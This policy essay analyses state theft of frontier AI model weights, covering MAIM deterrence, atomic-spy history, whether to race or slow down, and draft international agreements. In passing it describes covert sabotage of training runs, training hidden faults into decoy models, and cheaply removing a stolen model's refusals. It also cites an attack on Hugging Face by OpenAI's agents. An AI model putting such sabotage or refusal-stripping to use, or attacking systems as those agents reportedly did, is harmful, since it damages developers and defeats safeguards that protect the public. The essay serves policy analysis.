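Delaney argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that if China can keep stealing American weights while AI rapidly speeds up research, America may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

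A state that steals a model also learns what its rival has. Two equally advanced states that can't see each other's work may each suspect that the other is ahead. Each then builds faster, which seems to confirm the other's suspicion. Testing a copy of the rival's model could end this cycle, but only if the thief is sure it took the best one. Ordinary spying can also reveal how good a model is without copying it, so this argument supports letting rivals learn about each other's models rather than steal them.

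### Why closer rivals may be more dangerous

The calming effect depends on the thief being able to use what it steals. As Delaney points out, China's shortage of chips could leave it behind even with the same models. Faster progress would also make even a short lag matter more, as it does in AI 2027.

Theft may also frighten the leader. Suppose the leader could turn its current model into a decisive weapon in eight months. A follower with a stolen copy and fewer chips would probably need 40 months, but the leader can't rule out ten. Without the copy, the follower would first need at least another year to build an equal model. A leader that plans for the worst case could therefore spend 14 months on safety work and negotiations if there were no theft (12 + 10 − 8), but only two months if there were (10 − 8).

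A leading state that expects to lose its advantage may also use it while it lasts, by demanding concessions or even attacking. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that some writers expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, but reply that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

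The calming effect is also weaker if the theft stays secret. The thief knows it has nearly caught up, but the victim still thinks it is far ahead and may take a harder line in a dispute. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it, and that both sides might expect to win.

If the victim discovers the theft, it may become more hostile. Governments expect some spying and often react little when they catch an ordinary spy. Finding a spy in an unexpectedly sensitive place is more alarming, because the victim has to wonder what else it has missed.

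Theft is most likely to calm a rivalry if both sides can steal, both know it, and both have the chips to use what they steal. America and China don't fit this description well. China has fewer good chips than America, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, although many Chinese developers publish their weights.

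### What did atomic spies change?

The best historical test is the Soviet theft of American nuclear secrets in the 1940s. Spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall each described the plutonium bomb, and having two sources reassured Soviet leaders that the design wasn't an American trick. Fuchs and Hall also passed on methods of separating uranium, while other spies supplied plans for a uranium plant and part of a bomb's trigger.

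The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway judges that it could have built a bomb without spying by 1951 or 1952, which would mean the theft saved two or three years. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put the saving at 18 months or more. Both estimates are hard to check because they depend on what would have happened without the theft. Soviet engineers were also helped by a general account of the project that the American government published in 1945.

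The theft ended the American monopoly sooner, but it did not make the two countries equal. By common estimates, the United States had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and the Soviet Union had about five. Rough parity came about two decades later.

The early Soviet bomb seems to have made the rivalry more dangerous at first. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet test, so the bomb came as a shock. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to continue. Fuchs's confession then raised fears that the Soviet Union might already be ahead on that weapon, because he knew about early American research on it. In March, Truman approved a faster programme.

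The Soviet bomb may also have encouraged war in Korea. A Soviet account of Stalin's talks with the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in spring 1950 lists the bomb among the reasons to expect America to stay out. North Korea invaded the South in June. But the Communist victory in China also made Stalin more confident, and nobody knows whether he would have refused Kim without the bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, and the American government rejected proposals to attack the Soviet Union before it built a large arsenal. Some historians and strategists credit the later calm to weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. If they are right, the rivalry became steadier because each side could hit back, and a stolen AI model would not provide that ability by itself.

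The atomic case probably understates how quickly stolen weights could matter. The Soviet Union had the plutonium design in 1945 but needed four more years to build reactors, produce plutonium and make the bomb work. Its uranium ore was poor because the Western allies had bought up most of the good ore. A state that steals weights can run them on chips it already owns, perhaps within months.

In other ways the nuclear comparison overstates the effect of a theft. A bomb design from 1945 still worked in 1950, while a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. And a state with enough warheads to destroy its enemy gains little from building more, but the owner of a good AI model might still fear a rival's better one.

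### How would MAIM use sabotage to keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to prevent a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. If one state sought dominance, its rivals would sabotage its project, and knowing this should make each state hold back. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds.

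The attacks would escalate in steps. States begin by spying. They can then turn to covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with training data or hackers quietly spoiling a training run. Open cyberattacks come next, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by missile strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities.

For this to work, states have to see enough of each other's research to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the clearest trigger be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They want states to discuss their triggers in advance and gradually add inspections.

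A reader defending MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* called theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft and sabotage also require similar access. An intruder needs read access to the weight files to copy them, and write access to those files or the training data to spoil the model. One compromised administrator might have both.

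A spy agency may have to chobetween stealing a model and sabotaging its training. If it ruins a training run, it gets a worse model to steal. It may also alert the developer and lose its access. An agency that expects to copy the next model therefore has a reason to put off sabotage, as long as it is confident its access will last.

Better security can take away both options, although particular defences work differently.

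| Defence | Effect on copying | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit on outgoing data | Makes it much slower | Little |
| Offline backups | Creates another copy to guard | Makes recovery faster |
| Isolated network | Blocks most remote theft | Blocks most remote tampering, but not attacks on the power supply |
| Underground data centre | Little | Protects against missiles |

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hardening also takes time, and a rival that can see it coming has only until it is finished to steal or strike. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise against hardening projects in ways that rivals would find threatening, and think security that could keep out a superpower is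 implausible anyway. Delaney goes further and lists not pursuing SL5 among the policies that MAIM's supporters could back.

This advice is awkward because Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Security would have to stop criminal gangs but leave major powers a way in, which means something like SL3. But a developer can't choose which states' spies get through, or make those states guard their copies well.

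### Would MAIM work?

MAIM depends on each rival knowing how close the others are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers argues that spies could count chips and data centres but miss a new algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials in January 2025. Research may also move too fast, or in too many laboratories, for a spy agency to follow. A state might then miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Each side may strike first if it fears that the other will attack by mistake.

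False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose, using invented rates, that there is a 1 per cent chance each month that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion. An agency would spot it 90 per cent of the time, but would also raise the alarm in 5 per cent of the other months. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be real. If testing stolen models cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, almost half would be real. This reduction in false alarms is the best argument for theft within MAIM, but AI Frontiers notes that little separates spying to monitor a rival from stealing its secrets to get ahead.

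Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a policy of acting on suspicion still needs to limit the damage from mistakes. The escalation ladder helps a little, since sabotaging a training run by mistake does much less harm than a mistaken missile strike.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that AI has no event as clear as a nuclear launch, because a state could advance in such small steps that none seemed worth a war. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute raises a similar doubt about whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where the line is. But a rival might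 not realise that its AI research had become intolerable, whereas it would know if it had blacked out a country.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that rivals must be able to detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

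Misattribution is another danger. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make it easier to imitate another country's hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a project whoever carries it out. That addresses deterrence, but a victim could still blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

Critics at RAND argued that the threat of sabotage may be too weak, because a state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still push states towards less risky research, make them spend more on protection, and show which states were determined to race.

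Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to cause a six-month delay, and then a 60 per cent chance that America will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can find each step plausible and still doubt the whole scheme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

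### What would a victim do after detecting a theft?

The government would first have to find out what had happened. Unusual network traffic might show that terabytes had left the network, but not whether they contained the newest model or a useless part of one. Investigators would then try to identify the thief from the hackers' tools, their servers and intelligence from inside foreign agencies. Such clues can mislead, as when Russian hackers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics and planted false ones pointing to North Korea.

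Past cases suggest that the public response would be slow and mostly legal or economic.

| Case | What the spies took or allegedly took | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military hackers, 2014 | Companies' trade secrets | Charges against five officers |
| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | Records of about 22 million people | No public sanctions on China |
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Designs for Micron's memory chips | Criminal charges and a ban on American supplies |
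| SolarWinds, 2020 | Data from government agencies and companies | Sanctions on Russia and ten expulsions |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Emails from many organisations | Joint public blame with allies |

Indictments are easy to bring and rarely put foreign officers in prison, but they may help in negotiations. In September 2015, after further threats of sanctions, China and the United States agreed not to steal companies' secrets for commercial gain. American officials disagreed about how well China kept the agreement.

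The Fujian Jinhua case is probably the closest to weight theft, because it involved valuable technology and a Chinese company that could be cut off from American suppliers. The supply ban stopped most of the company's plans within months. But in 2024, more than five years after that punishment, an American judge acquitted the company because prosecutors hadn't proved their case.

Chip restrictions would be an obvious response to the theft of an AI model, since they would also limit the model's use. But America has less left to threaten China with, because Nvidia has already stopped shipping its licensed H200s there and America restricted remote access in November. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by limiting exports of rare earths. Sanctions might work better against a smaller country or a private company. Banerjee expects exposure to harm the diplomatic relations of any state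 that steals a frontier model, which gives a thief another reason to hide the theft.

Cyber retaliation is likely too, but the public might never hear about it. Destroying the stolen copy would be hard because the thief can keep spares on machines with no internet connection. The victim could attack the data centres that run the model, but those centres may also serve hospitals, banks or the army.

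An easier form of sabotage begins before the theft. In the early 1980s, after a KGB officer told France which Western technologies Soviet spies wanted, the CIA reportedly arranged for them to obtain faulty designs and parts. An AI developer could similarly train a hidden fault into a decoy model, or just claim that a real stolen model contained one, which could leave the thief searching for months. Delaney describes the reverse, in which China claims to have planted hidden faults in American models so that America stops trusting them.

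A military response to theft seems unlikely, since no nuclear-armed state has openly gone to war with another over stolen secrets. But that record is only a partial guide, because those thefts didn't threaten to give the thief overwhelming power. A government that thought a stolen research model would soon do so might be more willing to attack.

### When might spying look like preparation for sabotage?

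Spying and sabotage begin in much the same way. Building Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2009, required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. A victim who finds an intruder early may not be able to tell whether the intruder meant to gather information, steal or destroy.

Investigators sometimes infer an intruder's purpose from its choice of target. In 2024 American agencies concluded that a Chinese hacking group called Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt power, water and transport systems, partly because its targets didn't fit ordinary spying. This inference is harder at an AI developer, because spies and saboteurs would both have reason to break into the servers that hold the weights.

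Some signs would still help distinguish theft from sabotage. Someone who only wants to copy a model has little reason to touch the cooling or power controls. Large outgoing transfers suggest theft, while changes to training data suggest sabotage. But an intruder may do both, and a spy who changes a file to hide their tracks could look like a saboteur.

A public policy of MAIM would make innocent explanations harder to believe, because the victim would know that its rival regards spying as the first step in escalation. Bad timing would also make them harder to believe. A break-in discovered during a crisis over Taiwan could look like the start of an attack, even if the spies had arrived a year earlier.

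The victim of a theft may also have to act before it knows whether the intruder sabotaged the model as well. Comparing the current weights with a trusted offline copy can show whether someone altered the stored files, but not whether someone tampered with the training data. A developer that couldn't rule out tampering might have to repeat months of training, in which case the theft would delay it as much as sabotage would.

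## Does the risk of theft favour racing or slowing down?

Even before any theft happens, the risk of it also affects the leader's choice of whether to develop AI as fast as it can. People who favour racing usually argue that a rival will build dangerously powerful AI whatever the leader does, that whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage, and that a responsible winner can use that advantage to make AI safe or to defend itself. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks drawing the practical conclusion that "every month counts".

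Theft mainly undermines the claim that the advantage lasts. Suppose a leader spends enough to make 18 months' worth of progress a year while its rival makes 12. Without theft, the lead grows by six months' worth of progress each year. But if a spy copies each new model, as in the earlier example of repeated theft, the rival stays two to five months behind however much the leader spends. Both sides reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and the leader has no more time for safety work than before.

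Theft also weakens the claim that a rival will reach the same capabilities anyway, because it is another way for the rival to follow the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow the American companies. Chinese developers follow by distilling American models, copying methods that already work, and buying training materials months later at a fraction of the price.

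The estimate depends heavily on work by IFP, an American think tank. IFP calculated that the top American developers' computing advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. There is little evidence for the distillation figure, and nobody has estimated the share due to theft. But if the figure is roughly right, much of the rival's speed comes from the leader's work.

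Some critics argue that, even without theft, being first may not bring a lasting advantage. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the assumption that new AI capabilities would spread through an army almost immediately. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

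### When does theft change the best choice?

*Against racing to AGI* presents the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The second column of the table gives the paper's payoffs for one state. The third adds a 60 per cent chance that whichever state is behind catches up by theft, which would turn a one-sided race into an even one.

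| What the two states do | Payoff without theft | Payoff with a 60% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 2.8 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 1.2 |

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's model, racing is always the better choice for a state when there is no theft. With theft, a state does better by holding back if its rival also holds back (a payoff of 3, against 2.8 for racing), but it should still race if its rival is racing (2 against 1.2). Holding back together becomes the better choice once the chance of theft passes 50 per cent. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so this threshold isn't a forecast.

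*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back and races only because it expects the other to race. The paper reaches the same conclusion without relying on theft, based on the dangers of war and of losing control of the AI.

### Why would a racer put security first?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants America to win the race but accepts that theft could make winning worthless. In "Lock Down the Labs", from his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he concludes that America must secure its developers first so that it has a lead worth defending. He thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, while one to two months would leave none.

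Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can automate AI research, just before progress takes off. China could then start its own takeoff even if it had been far behind, and both countries would rush through the most dangerous period. He considers the theft of GPT-4's weights unimportant by comparison. He thinks developers must protect their algorithmic secrets years earlier than their weights, because they are already discovering the methods that future models will use.

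He answers the complaint that security slows research by comparing a country that keeps 90 per cent of its speed with one that loses its whole advantage to thieves. In a less extreme case, a theft would take ten months off the leader's lead. Slowing down by 10 per cent loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so the security is worth the slowdown if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by at least 12 percentage points.

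A single company may still refuse to accept that delay, because it would fall behind its American competitors while the whole country shared the benefit. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons and wants every American developer to accept the same delay.

He also warns that security takes years to build. A developer that starts too late must either carry on and let China take the result, or wait and risk losing its lead. AI 2027 assumes that a crash programme would take a year to get from SL3 to SL5. ChinaTalk puts the American lead at about nine months, counting unreleased models, so a developer that waited for the crash programme to finish would use up the whole lead.

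In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and the public record can't show whether he was right.

### Would a secure lead be safe?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let one state overpower all others, rivals should see a project to build it as a threat to their survival, and would have good reason to spy on it and perhaps to attack it. A state that races must therefore expect a much larger effort to steal its models than it faces today.

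Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing state to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, it might keep the project secret, or its rivals might believe they can still win. The first contradicts the racers' own assumption that states are well informed. They think the scale of the project makes secrecy almost impossible. Rivals will only believe they can win if the race is close, in which case the leader can't be sure of winning.

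Hendrycks and Khoja's warning about Russia implies that rivals are less likely to attack while they can still hope to steal. If so, Aschenbrenner's plan risks more than the leader losing its lead when security fails, because a rival that can no longer steal may turn to sabotage or force.

The problem is serious only if superintelligence would be decisive and arrive suddenly. Katzke and Futerman don't try to show that it would, and they note that other states could keep up if progress were gradual. A government that only wants better technology than China's has much less reason to fear an attack, and ordinary security would serve it well.

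### Can a fast leader outrun the thieves?

Someone who favours racing can reply that security will improve, that stolen models soon go out of date, and that the leader has more chips. Security can improve, but racing makes that less likely, because strict security slows research and a company in a close race will put off anything that slows it down.

The ageing of stolen models is a better reply, but it protects only a leader that keeps moving, and only against occasional theft.

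The strongest reply is that the leader has more chips. The top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, according to IFP's figures in ChinaTalk. Under the budget shares assumed earlier, a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, equal staff and a perfect copy of the weights would have about a seventh of the leader's research capacity (16^0.7 ≈ 7).

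Aschenbrenner was less confident. He thought China might well build more computing power than America and worry less about safety, in which case equally good models would be enough for it to win. So far China has not built more than America, but that could change.

However, an advantage in chips is also a reason to think that the leader has room to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates that ten times as much computing is worth one to two years. If most of the American lead comes from chips, which a spy can't copy, then both theft and caution would reduce that lead by less than the racing argument assumes.

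### What happens if the leader slows down alone?

Suppose the leader's best internal model is nine months ahead and the leader stops. A rival that keeps its usual pace catches up in nine months. If it relied on the leader for half its progress, it needs 18. If it steals the model and takes two months to set it up, it needs only two. Good security could therefore be worth seven to 16 months of pause in this example. (Only the nine months comes from an estimate.)

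A leader that keeps developing AI can pull ahead again after a theft, but one that has paused can't unless it resumes. If the leader doesn't discover the theft, it may continue a pause that it would otherwise have ended.

A pause also limits the damage from theft, because models that haven't been trained can't be stolen. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) argues for slowing American companies down even without an agreement with China, partly because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

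Weak security also affects when to slow down. AI Futures Project would normally save most of the extra time for late in the process, when the danger is greatest and capable AI can help with safety research. But it says it might be better to spend more time at lower capability levels if protection against theft and distillation is weak. If a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen each month, the chance of theft is 26 per cent over six months and 46 per cent over a year.

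A pause could also free engineers to work on security, and researchers who aren't hurrying to finish a model may tolerate more inconvenient security measures. Neither happens automatically, since a company could move those engineers to products instead.

### Which weights does each kind of pause expose?

| What the developer stops | What a thief can still take | What changes for a rival |
|---|---|---|
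| Training better models | All existing models, including unreleased ones | It has nothing newer to steal or distil |
| Using new models for AI research | The new models | It can use a stolen copy for research the developer has postponed |
| Releasing new models | A growing stock of private models | It has to wait longer to distil them, so theft is worth more |

A pause in training doesn't make existing weights safer. The simplest version of a pause in AI Futures Project's plan would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. That could put copies of the weights on more servers, all of which the companies would have to protect.

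A limit on internal use has a different weakness because a thief would not obey it. AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A thief that copied a model as soon as training ended and took two months to set it up could use it for research seven months before the developer could. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the model offline during the nine months, but not if it sells access to the model during that time.

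ChinaTalk expects delays in public release to preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it. If American companies held back their models for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. This argument is convincing for distillation but weaker for theft, because a thief can take a model before its release. If a developer that now waits three months waited nine, a thief's possible head start over distillers would grow from three months to nine.

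Better defences against distillation also give rivals more reason to steal weights, because learning from a model's answers becomes harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

Enforcing a slowdown can also create security risks. The AI Futures Project wants companies to spend perhaps a quarter of their computing on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. Publication would discourage them from secretly using that computing to improve their models, but it could reveal useful methods to rivals. The plan therefore allows exceptions, such as for code that shows a model's architecture.

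Outside inspectors pose a smaller risk of the same kind, because an evaluator with an employee's access is one more person a spy could recruit. Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide. Intellectual property may be an excuse, but a spy could learn more from an evaluator who can see more.

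### What did the developers propose in 2026?

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI research. IFP interprets pacing as a conditional policy, in which experts set thresholds for dangerous research and companies move resources elsewhere if they cross one.

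Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He proposed evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among developers in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not want to halt training.

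Amodei also argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he called for chip restrictions, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and his company made the same promise to admit evaluators.

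The US and Chinese governments were less welcoming. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises Amodei for asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims conflict less than they seem to. A leader that slows down alone uses up its lead, so it needs to protect the lead by other means, such as better security. The criticism is stronger if the aim is to persuade China to slow down too, because China may see those measures as part of the race.

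In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He suggested laws to require testing, audits and risk assessments that cover security, as well as evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

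The speed limit would make companies wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. That is close to the two months assumed here for setting up a stolen copy, so a quick thief could start using the model for research at about the same time as its developer. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait and to delay one large training run by six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much these measures would delay further progress. The figures are medians from an AI Futures Project model, and he calls those for the longer wait very uncertain.

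| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every improved model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait for every improved model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

If Lifland is right, the six-week delay to the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic would then lose very little of its lead but also gain very little time for safety or security.

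Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing to China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far more time than America's lead would give it if it slowed down alone. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei implies, and that China might struggle to advance the frontier by itself.

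### When does the risk of theft support each course?

Racing makes most sense if the rival is close behind through its own work, will race whatever the leader does, and can steal weights only occasionally. A leader with far more chips could then stay ahead of a rival using stolen models. But winning would achieve little unless the lead was large enough for the leader to use some of it for safety work.

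If the leader is ahead by more time than the security work will take, it should do that work first and accept slower research. Starting early slows research the least.

Slowing down at once is better if security is weak and can't improve quickly, and if much of the rival's progress comes from the leader's. The best time to slow down is just before the leader trains a model that could automate AI research, because after that every month of weak security puts a much more valuable model at risk. But if a capable rival already has a copy of the leader's best model and enough chips to use it, a pause by the leader alone will last only until the rival starts to overtake it.

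The evidence from late 2026 supports slowing down more than racing. Security at the leading developers is probably too weak to stop a determined state, Chinese companies seem to depend heavily on American progress, and America has many more chips than China. These conditions support holding back the most capable research models while developers strengthen their security, but not a unilateral pause of several years, because America's lead is probably less than a year and an unnoticed theft could already have shortened it.

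## What could international agreements require about theft and security?

A leader that slows down alone may soon lose its lead, so people who want a long slowdown usually want rivals to agree to one. The agreements they propose mostly limit training, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and is hard to hide. But a thief with a finished model doesn't need the training run, so a state that obeys the limit could still have its best model stolen and run in a country that ignores it.

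The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears superintelligence would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a limit that 50 to 100 models had passed by mid-2025, and inspect every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

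By their estimate, 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations and two years to reach the limit. At that speed, training a model with 10^26 operations would take 200 years. But the same 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a stolen model with a trillion weights at one byte each. The remaining 280 gigabytes are enough to run 56 copies, if each needs another 5 gigabytes, as assumed earlier. The cluster is small enough to be exempt from inspection.

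A thief could also train the stolen model further. The draft caps further training of older models at 10^23 operations, which 16 H100s could do in about ten weeks. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than that.

Theft matters most if states sign an agreement late. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because controlling the use of existing models would take much more intrusive inspections. If such a model leaked, the head of the coalition's technical body could immediately lower the limit on uninspected chips for up to 30 days without the members' approval. Halving the limit to eight H100s would still allow 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-weight model if the thief rounded each weight to half a byte, which would somewhat reduce its quality. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips are also already hard to find.

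### Who would have to secure what?

None of the MIRI draft's first 13 articles requires a state or developer to protect its own weights to a named standard. Most of the security duties fall on the inspectors and the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate the checks.

| Article | Security duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| IV, on training | Supervise and log inspectors' access to training data, and prevent copying | The state being inspected |
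| IV | Take no data or storage devices out of the building | Inspectors |
| IV | Maintain "robust security practices" | Technical body |
| VII, on the use of chips | Allow for less foreign access and more automated checks at sensitive sites | Technical body |
| X, on information and inspections | Protect the commercial and state secrets it receives | Technical body |
| X | Report only what bears on the agreement | Inspectors |
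| XIII, on testing models | Keep states away from models they didn't train, unless the owner agrees | Technical body |

"Robust" doesn't correspond to any of RAND's security levels. The technical body answers to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. These articles don't provide for an outside audit of the technical body's security.

Articles X and XIII also conflict. Under Article IV, the technical body can demand a copy of any model whose training it monitors. Article X requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered, while Article XIII denies states access to each other's models. If Article X prevailed, the two governments could get foreign weights without stealing them. If Article XIII prevailed, the technical body would still hold many countries' models, which spies would want. The damage would be small at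 first because these models fall below the training limit, but better methods would make models of that size more capable.

The draft also protects some hacking. Article II includes cyber capabilities among the "national technical means" that states may use to check on each other, and Article X forbids states to interfere with those means or hide violations from them. The spying must be consistent with international law, but lawyers disagree about how that law applies to spying. A state whose hackers were caught inside a developer's network could claim they were only checking compliance. Negotiators could reduce this problem by allowing states to look for forbidden training but not to copy weights.

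The philosopher William MacAskill would have countries build advanced AI together rather than stop developing it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he sketches a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would have to make its models impossible to steal even through "state-level cyberattacks". This requirement is close to SL5 but doesn't mention insiders.

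The founders would encrypt the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and each would hold a part. Unlocking them would take the consent of six of the nine founders (two-thirds). MacAskill proposes this to stop the United States from seizing the project, but it would also hinder outside thieves. If each founder independently had a 20 per cent chance of losing its part to spies, the chance of losing six or more would be about 0.3 per cent. The split would not protect a running model, which has to be decrypted. If all nine countries ran the model in their data centres, and each had the same 20 per cent chance of losing a running copy, the chance of at least one theft would be 87 per cent (1 − 0.8⁹).

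MacAskill also proposes giving outsiders less reason to steal. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its profits, while those that didn't would be shut out of AI-related trade. This might satisfy a small country that mainly wants the economic benefits. It would be less likely to satisfy China, which MacAskill would encourage to join but not as a founder, because China would fear depending on a model that its rivals could switch off.

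In the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower standard that amounts to roughly SL3. They ask governments to track advanced chips, protect weights and research secrets, and require developers to build in safeguards against misuse. They compare this to keeping nuclear, chemical and biological materials from terrorists. Each state would mostly police its own companies.

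An agreement could instead require every party to reach a security level such as SL4. But inspectors would have to check compliance, and studying a developer's defences would teach them how to get past them. States already face this problem with nuclear material. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as amended in 2005, obliges them to protect it from theft, but they do their own checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams to review a state's security only when invited.

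### Can inspectors check a model without seeing it?

Inspectors checking a limit on training have a similar problem. The more they see, the surer they can be that a state is complying, but the more they could leak. Scher and colleagues accept this as a drawback of their plan. The methods they list, and an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* in the last row, differ in how much they reveal.

| Method | What inspectors learn | How mature it is |
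|---|---|---|
| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone moves or opens the equipment | Routine at nuclear sites |
| Measuring power, heat and network traffic | Roughly what the chips are doing | Possible now, but not enough alone |
| Slow cables between chips | That large-scale training is impractical | Suits the methods of 2025 |
| Repeating some of the declared work | Whether the operator described it honestly | Still being researched |
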